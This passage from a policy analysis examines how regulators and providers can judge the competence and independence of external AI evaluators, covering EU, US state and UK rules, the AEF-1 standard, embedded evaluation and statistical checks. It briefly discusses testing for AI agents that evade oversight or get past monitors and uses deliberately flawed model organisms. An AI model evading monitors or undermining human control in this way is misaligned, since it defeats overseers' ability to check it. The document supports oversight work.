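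In Virginia, a state commission is studying whether to license AI auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The group advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft would let federal law override state AI regulation for three years, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported in June. The draft would also extend mandatory audits well beyond the Illinois version, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. If it passed, it might suspend some of the state criteria before anyone had used them.

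### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK has concentrated on the people who carry out AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of that market, so fewer companies could provide an outside review than the total suggests.

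The roadmap lists a shortage of skills as one of the market's main problems, because assurance work requires a combination of technical, legal and ethical knowledge that few people have. It compares three remedies: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It proposes starting with individuals, because certifying methods and accrediting firms both depend on technical standards that are still immature. The first steps are a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, which could later form the basis of a certification scheme.

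This order is sensible but slow. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, and the official website now labels the document as published under a previous government. A provider therefore shouldn't plan on a British certificate for AI assurers being available soon.

### The requirements compared

| Rule | What the reviewer examines | Credentials and experience | Method | Organisational safeguards |
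|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Appendix 3.4 | A model | A doctorate, publications or three years' work, or the equivalent | Having developed a recognised method is another way to qualify | Security measures for deep access to the model |
| Code, Appendix 3.5 | A model | Significant subject expertise and experience of evaluating models | The evaluator's own, within the rules of Appendix 3 | Information security and confidentiality |
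| EU scientific panel | Models and systems | Up-to-date expertise, with details in each call | Depends on the task | Independence from providers, public declarations of interest |
| Notified bodies | High-risk systems | Staff who know the type of system, the data and the law | Procedure in the AI Act | Independence, confidentiality, insurance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Management processes | Knowledge of AI and of auditing | Procedure in the standards | Impartiality and confidentiality |
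| Illinois | A developer's compliance, mainly its processes | Experience of working with AI safety specialists | Generally accepted auditing standards | No financial interest, no payment by result |
| California (SB 813) | Models and systems | Staff with sufficient technical expertise | Applicants submit their methods for approval | Independence, management of conflicts of interest |

Auditors and certifiers mostly follow procedures that someone else wrote, while people who evaluate models often have to design their own. Experience of audits is therefore a poor qualification for evaluating models. A provider that hires a well-known accounting firm to test its model for biological risk would get careful records, but it should also ask who will design the experiments.

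### Four hard cases

#### The clinician

Under Appendix 3.4, a psychiatrist who has treated suicidal teenagers for 15 years but has never tested a model could supply the subject knowledge for a team that studies harmful manipulation. The provider would have to be able to explain why the clinical work is directly relevant to that risk, and other team members would supply the technical skill. The psychiatrist couldn't be the sole external evaluator, because Appendix 3.5 requires experience evaluating models.

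Both results seem right. A clinician can recognise an indirect sign of suicide risk that an engineer would miss, but may not know that a different system prompt could change the model's answer. They also disagree a lot when scoring answers about mental health, so the provider still needs several clinicians.

#### The red teamer without a degree

A 20-year-old red teamer who left school at 16 has spent 18 months breaking AI models for prize money and regularly beats professional testers. The red teamer has neither a doctorate nor three years of work experience, but the provider could rely on "equivalent research or engineering experience", or on the second qualification if the red teamer has published a testing tool that many evaluators use.

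The Code therefore allows the appointment, but a cautious compliance officer might still prefer a weaker tester with a doctorate, because that choice needs no explanation. People often treat an indicative list as a minimum. For cyber risk this would be a serious mistake, since the team has to match the skills of real attackers, who don't need degrees. The provider should hire the red teamer and record the evidence of their skill, such as ten confirmed attacks on models that other testers had passed as safe.

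#### The field without track records

Evaluating AI agents that try to evade oversight is such a new field that strictly requiring three years' experience would exclude many of the people who work in it. The Code therefore also accepts study of the field or work in another field with directly transferable knowledge. For example, a security tester who has spent a decade evading companies' intrusion alarms probably has useful ideas about how a model might get past a monitor.

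Almost anyone can claim transferable knowledge. A provider could, with some justification, describe a software tester, a chess grandmaster and a prison psychologist as experts in evasion. It helps to require a specific link between the old skill and a step in the new evaluation. The chess grandmaster would struggle to show such a link, but the intrusion tester can name five ways of avoiding detection and build a test for each.

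New fields also have few recognised methods. If only two groups have published a test for some risk, the second qualification favours those groups, who may then judge a model with a test they invented. Including someone who has criticised the test among the reviewers would be a good precaution, even if that person has never designed one.

#### The person who was harmed

None of the rules in the table names experience of harm as a qualification. But a man with diabetes who ended up in hospital after following a chatbot's advice to fast, for example, may know better than any expert how he phrased the question, why he trusted the answer and which warning he would have noticed. The nearest provision is in the Code's recitals, where signatories recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives" of civil society and other affected groups in understanding a model's effects. He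 could be consulted as one of these representatives, but the provision doesn't make him an evaluator.

There are fair reasons to keep people harmed by a model separate from the team that evaluates it. One person's case can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it occurs, and someone who is suing the company isn't independent. But leaving these people out entirely is also risky. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. The best solution is probably to pay them to help write the scenarios and comment on whether the simulated users behave like real patients, and to leave the measurement and the verdict to the evaluation team.

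### Are fixed qualifications premature?

Industry's main objection is that the field has no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging AI auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the auditor register for this reason. Its representative told a legislative committee that the bill was "premature", according to Citizen Portal. She argued that a register without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust. Customers might assume that registered auditors were competent, even though registration would not test their competence.

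The Transparency Coalition's chief executive replied that business couldn't function without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could bring the same public confidence to AI. He called the bill a good first step. The comparison is limited because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against, while an evaluator deciding whether a model gives serious help to attackers has far less guidance.

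Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), two founders of an AI assurance company, make a more historical case for going ahead. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, they concede that the Illinois law has no licence, certification or disciplinary board behind it and describes "a profession that does not exist", but they see this as normal. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of an insurance investigator's tests of electrical products in Chicago in 1894, and the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they credit with building the auditing profession. In their account, people first learn to measure a new technology, and a profession then forms around the measurement.

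That history gives some support to both sides. Electrical testers could see whether a wire overheated, and Congress could build on an existing profession of public accountants, whom New York had licensed since 1896. AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure several of the main risks, which supports the Chamber's view that it is too early for detailed criteria. But few people will train for a job that no customer has to pay for. The Illinois deadline gives firms a reason to start hiring and training now.

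Commercial interests also affect the debate. Companies that sell assurance benefit from demanding requirements that they already meet. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose company Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, points to a "giant loophole" in a White House AI deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. AI developers gain from cheap and lenient auditors, but they don't all oppose the new rules. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law, according to Malackowski and Malackowski.

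The Chamber has a strong argument against a fixed list of degrees and certificates, but most of the rules now in force don't contain such a list. The Code's list is indicative and allows equivalents, the scientific panel sets its criteria separately for each call, and California must review its criteria regularly. This flexibility lets self-taught red teamers and intrusion testers qualify, and it will let the criteria improve as the field learns what predicts good work. For now, it is a better choice than a rigid licence or no requirement.

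Who applies the criteria matters more when they are flexible. In California, a state agency will decide whether an applicant is competent. Under the Code and the Illinois law, the company under review makes the first decision, and an authority may question it later. A provider that relies on "equivalent" experience should therefore write down, before the evaluation starts, what each person can do, what evidence supports that, and which part of the work depends on it. For the red teamer, half a page and a list of confirmed attacks would be enough. Proposals outside the EU's Code go further on independent checks. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a national body to accredit evaluators.

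## Checking reviewers' competence and independence

Regulators need to check competence and independence separately, because a skilled evaluator may have a financial reason to go easy on a model and an independent one may miss serious flaws. In the hacking example, the provider has written half a page on why its self-taught red teamer is qualified. Before relying on that person's judgement, a regulator would want to confirm that the ten listed attacks were genuine and were the red teamer's own work, and to find out whether the red teamer owns shares in the provider.

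### Seven checks on competence

| Check | How it works | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Confirm degrees, jobs and certificates with whoever issued them | Invented or expired credentials | Whether the person does good work |
| References | Ask former clients and colleagues about particular jobs | Carelessness, exaggerated roles | Errors that nobody noticed at the time |
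| Published work | Read the candidate's papers and try their tools | Weak methods, narrow knowledge | Confidential work, and who did what in a team |
| Observed assessment | An experienced evaluator watches the team at work | Bad habits that a final report would hide | How the team works when nobody is watching |
| Cases with known answers | Reviewers examine material containing planted faults | Missed faults and false alarms | Skill at finding faults unlike the planted ones |
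| Repeat review | A second team does the same job with the same access | Findings that depend on who did the work | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Withdrawal of status | An authority suspends or removes an evaluator's approval | Nothing by itself, but it gives the other checks consequences | Bad work that nobody reports |

Checking documents, references and published work takes only a few hours per person and should catch most outright fraud. It works less well for people whose best work is confidential. Someone who has spent three years testing unreleased models may have no public record of that work. A former client could vouch for them, but that client is probably an AI company, which may prefer to recommend evaluators who caused it little trouble.

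Watching people work can reveal things they would never put in writing. For example, an observer might see a team discard four failed runs because they "looked wrong" and report only the six that succeeded. But people are more careful when someone is watching, and the observer has to know the job at least as well as the team does.

### Planted faults

The most direct way to test reviewers' skill is to give them cases with known answers. Suppose an examiner plants 20 faults in the records of an old hacking evaluation, such as a test run that a bug ended early or working attack code that the judge model marked as harmless. A reviewer finds 16 of them, or 80 percent. The 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 56 to 94 percent, so in the long run this reviewer might miss anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent of such faults.

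A pass mark of 16 would therefore produce many wrong decisions. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 80 percent would fail more than a third of the time, while one whose true rate is 60 percent would pass about one time in 20. If the examiner planted 100 faults and the reviewer found 80, the interval would narrow to about 71 to 87 percent, but the exam would take about five times as long.

The examiner also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to everything would find all 20 faults. If the records include 40 sound test runs and the reviewer objects to 10 of them, the false alarm rate is 25 percent. A provider that hired this reviewer would waste time investigating problems that don't exist.

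A good overall rate can also hide a weakness. Suppose 14 of the 20 planted faults are errors in the test code and six are unrealistic assumptions about attackers. A reviewer who finds all 14 coding errors but only two of the bad assumptions still finds 16 out of 20. That reviewer looks like an excellent choice for checking scripts and a doubtful one for judging what a criminal gang could do, though six faults are too few to be sure.

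These checks require an examiner who knows the right answers. Examiners can usually know them for hacking. For loss of control, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. An examiner could still give reviewers a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw, and see whether they find the flaw. Finding it would be real evidence of skill, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

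### Repeat reviews and withdrawal

A repeat review doesn't need an answer key, and it can give a rough idea of how many faults remain. Suppose Team A finds 12 faults in the provider's evaluation and Team B, without seeing Team A's list, finds 10. Eight faults are on both lists, so the teams have found 14 between them. Team B caught eight of Team A's 12, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all faults, its 10 finds imply a total of about 15:

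estimated total = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

So probably about one fault is still undiscovered. However, this estimate assumes that the two teams miss faults independently. If both consist of former penetration testers, they will tend to find the same technical errors and miss the same mistakes about how criminals choose their targets. Their findings will then overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low.

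Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that an oversight body could inspect audits by having their tests rerun. They also propose tracking how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Peer review is a cheaper version, in which a second team reads the report but doesn't rerun the tests. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, an EU network of model evaluators peer-reviewed outside assessments in 2025. Peer reviewers can find errors of reasoning, but they have to trust the original team's data.

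The threat of losing their status deters evaluators from doing bad work only if someone is likely to discover it. Withdrawing that status could also backfire while evaluators are scarce. If a regulator disqualified the only team able to test for some risk, the Code would let the provider go ahead without an outside test. Suspending the team for one type of evaluation, or requiring a second team to check its next three reports, would often be better.

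### What the audit literature expects of an auditor

Checking a reviewer's qualifications requires knowing which qualifications are needed, and much published work on AI auditing leaves this vague. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and analysed 58 about audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and fit their surroundings. Of the 58, 44.8 percent use the term "auditor", most often without indicating the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Two of the 58 describe audits that produce a standard or certification.

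Nearly two-thirds of the sources describe audits that people in several roles carry out together, and it is often unclear who leads the process and answers for the result. Developers of the audited system take part in 46.6 percent of the audits. They know the system best, but when an audit relies on them, someone else should reach the verdict.

These figures cover one specialised kind of audit, and most of the documents propose a method instead of applying one. Davis and colleagues ran their search in November 2024 and excluded the standards of two major bodies, ISO and IEEE, so the review doesn't measure how many standards exist. But it shows that a regulator can't simply adopt a definition of a competent auditor from this literature.

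### The AI Office's scoring system

The EU's AI Office is trying to write its own definition. In June 2026 it invited experts to discuss what it should require of the evaluators that providers hire under the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) did not cover the scientific panel or the independent experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate models on its behalf, so they may face different requirements.

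At an online workshop on 15 July, the Office presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected attended. The European Commission wants evaluators to have the expertise that the Code already requires and to be free of managerial, financial and operational influence from the provider.

The proposal got positive feedback, but participants also raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in a written report, which it published on 21 October 2026. It says the report reflects its current views, which may change as the field develops, so a provider shouldn't assume that an evaluator who would score well today will still do so next year.

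Participants had to show experience with high-quality evaluations or a strong record of writing about AI governance. This is a sensible way to get informed comments, but some participating organisations will presumably be scored under the system they helped to shape.

Any scoring system also has to settle whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for competence and 3 for independence, and another scores 6 for both. Their averages are the same, but the first evaluator's competence doesn't reduce the conflict of interest and may even make a biased report more convincing. A separate minimum for each criterion would avoid this problem, but more providers might then find no qualified evaluator and go ahead without one.

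### Tiered accreditation

Accreditation would move the checking from individual providers to a specialised body, which would confirm that an evaluator is competent for a stated kind of work. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme with several levels:

- **A foundation for individuals.** Every accredited auditor would show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics.
- **Specialist endorsements.** An auditor could add endorsements in areas such as evaluating capabilities, alignment, information security or biosecurity.
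- **Accreditation for organisations.** This would depend on their accredited staff and their systems for managing quality. Governments could require it when they buy AI services.
- **Limited roles for everyone else.** People without accreditation could still take part, for example by doing technical analysis.

This scheme would let the psychiatrist and the red teamer from the earlier examples contribute before passing any exam. It would also prevent a biosecurity specialist from presenting a general certificate as proof of cybersecurity skill. Brundage and colleagues want to offer extra training to academic researchers, who have many of the necessary technical skills and could help the field grow quickly.

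The scheme would need someone to enforce it. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of US-listed companies. The new non-profit would set standards that governments approve, inspect auditors' work, impose fines and revoke accreditation. To stop AI companies or auditors from capturing it, its board would include many people from outside both industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members.

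Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, such as METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit from more demand for audits. The proposal would also subject those organisations to inspection, so this interest is no reason to dismiss it. The bigger difficulty is that an oversight body with real powers may take a long time to create, as Brundage and colleagues concede. US lawmakers created the accounting board only after scandals such as Enron.

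Formal accreditation is also unusual elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions. Of these, 90 involve self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party. The most explicit certification scheme in the sample comes from Dubai's financial centre, which used its data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certifiers. Extending an existing regulator's powers may be faster than creating a new body, but a data protection office would have to hire people who understand model evaluation.

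### Independence under AEF-1

None of these checks shows whether an evaluator is free to report bad news. The most prominent attempt to define that freedom is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, dates the standard to 4 December 2025 on its *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) names METR, RAND and SecureBio among the other founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

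AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. As summarised by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, evaluators need:

- at least open-ended access to send the model queries, and ideally access to its internals;
- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests;
- enough time to be thorough;
- control over the evaluation's scope and methods and over how they present the results.

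The standard's independence rules require that the provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (Section 2.2) and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation (Section 2.4). A checklist turns the disclosure rule into specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. Brundage and colleagues note that the standard also prohibits payment that depends on the results.

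#### Gaps in the checklist

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules have serious loopholes. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves their AI company and then evaluates it. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary. The founder has a strong reason to write a favourable report, but no question on the checklist specifically covers his situation.

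The checklist's clearest gap is that its employment question covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses someone who left the provider last month, recently finished a consulting job there, or hopes to join it soon. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. A member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have revealed the job talks even though the checklist didn't specifically ask about them.

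Another gap is that Section 2.2 prohibits control by the provider under evaluation but doesn't mention control by the provider's rivals, which might gain from a harsh report. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. For comparison, two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing company discuss treatment guidelines but not vote on the affected recommendations.

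Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard is too lax about family and friends, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could fairly reply that the general duty in Section 2.4 already covers any relevant conflict, but people under time pressure tend to answer only the specific questions they are asked. Adding "or in the past four years, or in current negotiations" to the employment question would fix much of the problem with almost no extra work.

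Disclosure is a much lighter requirement than exclusion, which matters because the field is small and many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that build them. A four-year ban would remove a lot of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a lead auditor couldn't directly own shares in the company under audit, and anyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, people who recently left the company could do narrow technical work as subcontractors. A lead auditor might then sign off on work that a former employee really did, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this could happen under any rules.

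#### Future access

Bak-Coleman's hardest objection to fix is that AEF-1 can't stop a provider from using future access as leverage. An evaluator with full access and freedom to publish may still soften a finding so that the provider will grant it access again.

Adan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that independent evaluators need freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough stability to continue over time. They applied these criteria to 12 African evaluation projects and to joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one of those tests, Kenyan researchers built new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access it needed were at most partly independent.

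AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation, so an evaluator can meet them and still lose its access a month later. A regulator could reduce the pressure this puts on evaluators by requiring the provider to give written reasons when it drops one. A three-year contract would help more than a contract for a single release.

### Ties between evaluators and the industry

The wider dispute is about who pays the evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between the forum's twelve member organisations, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds a lot of work on catastrophic risks from AI. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of one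 member organisation advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran an AI programme at one of the charities. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies.

He judges the evaluators by METR's own test, which is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in an assessment after seeing every potential conflict in full, so appearances matter as well as actual influence. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the problem is the overall structure, whatever any individual intends. After this first essay, people involved in the forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard, which led him to criticize it.

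The links don't prove that any evaluator has changed a finding. They could create bias in either direction, since a donor who fears an AI catastrophe may like alarming results, while one who owns shares in an AI company may not. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports other attacks on evaluators over their ties to effective altruism. A regulator that relies on one of these evaluators should expect questions about such ties and have the funding details ready.

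Researchers disagree about whether charitable money helps or harms independence. Adan and colleagues count grants as resources that the evaluator controls, because the AI company can't withdraw them. They count free computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. Bak-Coleman looks instead at how the donor became rich. Both are right about different risks, since a grant protects an evaluator against a provider that dislikes a report, but doesn't help if the donor would lose money because of it.

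Fees from providers are also hard to manage. In other kinds of auditing, a client usually becomes a concern when it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier AI companies, at equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent and eleven to stay below 10. That could be most of the market, if the early estimate of 5 to 15 providers with systemic-risk duties is right. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists wants its proposed national clearinghouse to fund evaluators as well as accredit them, because providers currently choose their own assessors. This would weaken providers' influence, but evaluators would then depend on the clearinghouse and its budget.

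### Embedded evaluation: access and closeness

The tension between knowing a provider well and staying independent of it is greatest in embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access inside a provider for an extended period. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to accept such teams and committed Anthropic to doing so. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors working inside banks.

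An evaluator who works inside the provider for six months has far better access than ordinary external testers, who have sometimes had a model for only a week. The evaluator can see models that the company never releases, read incident records, and ask an engineer why a monitoring tool was off over a weekend. But by then the evaluator has also had lunch with that engineer many times, which makes it harder to write a report that delays the engineer's project, even if nobody applies any pressure.

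Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Readers can discount METR's findings if they want to because it disclosed these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

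The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, tries to keep the access while limiting the provider's influence. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as the heads of several evaluation organisations, ask for five things:

1. **Independence.** Frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
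2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company should embed more than one organisation and let them publish their disagreements.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, subject only to limited, temporary redactions.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** This covers lawsuits and the loss of funding after an unflattering report.
5. **Deep access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments would see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

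Embedding several organisations is probably the best protection against evaluators becoming too friendly with the staff, because an evaluator who does is likely to report less than the others. The protection from retaliation addresses Bak-Coleman's point about future access more directly than AEF-1 does. However, the letter has no legal force and sets no cooling-off period for former employees. The signatories write that the list isn't comprehensive and that conditions like these should be increasingly codified and enforced.

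Public officials could replace private evaluators. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. Officials wouldn't depend on the provider's fees or goodwill to keep their jobs, though they could still grow close to its staff or hope to work there later. Martino Lena considers access necessary but insufficient, because providers also decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions.

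Evaluators also need specific claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if nobody acts on their findings. Cotra questions talk of verification at this stage because companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. An embedded team can do little to check a broad claim such as "our model is aligned", so a provider could start with narrower ones. For example, the team can check the claim that "our monitor reads every command that our internal agents run" by comparing two sets of logs.

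### Questions for January 2027

The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November lists the questions it wants to discuss:

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | What should embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline from the July workshop? How should confidential work count towards their record? Should there be public tiers, and who would do the grading? |
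| Access | Should they see internal models, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods? Should access be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term? Who settles disputes about widening the scope? |
| Transparency | What may evaluators publish? On what grounds may a provider redact or delay a report, and for how long? |
| Other aspects | Which systemic risks suit this method? Do evaluators need cooling-off periods or rotation? |

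Rotating evaluators helps keep them independent, but each new evaluator has to learn the provider's systems. If that takes three months, evaluators on six-month terms would spend half their time learning. On two-year terms they would spend only an eighth, but they would have much longer to make friends with the provider's staff. Staggering these terms could help. If one member of a four-person team left every six months, the team would always include both an experienced member and a newcomer.

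Public grades for evaluators would help a provider choose one, and would make a poor choice harder to defend. But a grade based mainly on published work would favour established groups, and one based on confidential work would be hard for outsiders to check. The Office could partly solve this by testing evaluators itself on cases with planted faults, so an unknown team could prove its skill in a few days.

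Redaction may be the most contentious topic, because some secrecy is justified. Suppose an embedded team stages 50 attacks and the provider's monitor misses 12. Publishing which attacks got through would help criminals, so the provider has a good reason to redact those details, but a much weaker reason to redact the number of misses. The Office asks whether reports should indicate what the provider redacted and whether the redactions affect the conclusions. If they did, a reader who couldn't see the number would at least know that its removal affected the conclusions.

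## Combining both kinds of evidence into a compliance decision

When a provider decides whether to release a model, it may have benchmark scores, a judge model's grades, expert opinions and an external evaluator's report, some of which may conflict. The provider has to turn this evidence into an argument that a regulator can check. A good way to start is a table with one row per claim, since a single legal requirement may need several claims that rest on different evidence.

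### The evidence table

Part of the table for the hacking example might look like this, with invented results:

| Requirement | Claim | Evidence | Uncertainty | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods (Article 55) | The model solves just under half of hacking exercises like the published ones | It solved 18 of 40 with full elicitation | 30 to 60% on similar exercises; no information about industrial control systems | A script; two engineers read the logs for cheating |
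| Use safeguards that withstand attack (Code, Measure 5.1) | Fewer than 2% of replies to attackers give real help | 100,000 replies from automated red teaming, of which experts read 2,000 | 1.1 to 1.7% | A judge model and four security testers |
| Keep cyber risk acceptable (Code, Measure 4.1) | A criminal gang couldn't use the model to attack hospitals before they install patches | Six testers' review of two risk scenarios | One tester disagrees about small hospitals, which patch slowly | The testers, then the chief risk officer |
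| Report serious incidents without undue delay (Article 55) | Staff notice most serious attacks within a day | They noticed 46 of 50 staged attacks in time | 81 to 98%; real attacks may be harder to notice | Internal auditors |

The uncertainty column needs an entry even when nobody can give a number. For a test, the entry should cover sampling error and the situations the test left out. For a review, it should cover any dissent and what would change the reviewers' minds.

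The last column shows whether people have been checking their own work. Kim and colleagues' assurance procedure uses a similar tool, a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. In their view, a system's development process and its results each give only part of the picture. Likewise, good incident records can't make up for weak safeguards, so a provider shouldn't average the rows.

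Some rows in the table depend on others. For example, if the safeguards turned out to fail 5 percent of the time, the six testers would have to reconsider their opinion, because they had assumed a failure rate below 2 percent. Noting these dependencies in the table makes it easier to see which judgements to review when a number changes.

### The Model Report

Providers that follow the Code submit their argument to the AI Office in a Model Report. In the European Commission's text, Commitment 7 requires it to contain:

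- **A description of the model.** This covers how the provider trained it, what it can do, how people are expected to use it, which versions exist, and the system prompt.
- **Reasons for proceeding.** The provider explains why the risks are acceptable, when that reasoning would no longer hold, how it made the decision, and whether outsiders influenced it.
- **Evaluation results.** These include all results that bear on the systemic risks, how the provider ran, scored and elicited each evaluation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.
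- **Safeguards and their limits.**
- **External reports.** The provider includes any available reports from external evaluators and explains why it chose them. If it used none, it explains which exception applied.
- **Changes in the wider risk landscape.** For example, the model's written reasoning may have become harder for people to follow.

Five samples can show the Office what a test was like, but they are too few to check the reported rate. If 1.3 percent of outputs break a rule, five random outputs will include a violation only about 6 percent of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, and officials who doubt the reported rate should do so.

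The provider must give the Office access to the full report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore not start reading until launch day or later.

### Risk tiers and safety margins

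Measure 4.1 of the Code governs the report's central claim, that the risks are acceptable. For each systemic risk, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The provider may also use other measures, such as the model's propensities. If tiers don't suit a risk, the provider can choose different criteria, except for the four risks that every signatory has to assess.

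The provider then adds a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that attackers might get around. Suppose its highest tier for cyber offence starts at a 20 percent success rate in attacks on a copy of a hospital network. The model succeeds in 12 of 120 attempts, or 10 percent, but sampling error alone allows a true rate of up to about 17 percent. With the previous model, external testers succeeded 1.3 times as often as the provider's own team. Multiplying 17 percent by 1.3 to allow for this gives about 22 percent, which is above the threshold for the highest tier.

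The provider could object that this calculation combines two pessimistic assumptions, and that 1.3 times the measured rate is only 13 percent. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Experts also have to justify the 20 percent limit.

It is best to settle these questions before anyone sees the results. The provider must describe and justify its tiers in its written safety framework and confirm that framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Any later version needs a date and a list of changes with reasons. A regulator can therefore check whether the provider raised a limit, say from 15 to 20 percent, just after the model scored 17 percent.

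### Screening by software, checking by experts

The evidence for the safeguards comes from a test in two stages. In this invented example, a judge model screens 100,000 outputs and flags 3,000. Experts then read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged outputs:

| | Outputs | Experts read | Violations they found | Estimated violations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 500 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,010 to 1,270 |
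| Not flagged | 97,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 194 | 40 to 570 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 193 | 1,334 | 1,130 to 1,730 |

The estimates come from multiplying the size of each group by the share of violations in its sample:

3,000 × 190/500 + 97,000 × 3/1,500 = 1,140 + 194 = 1,334

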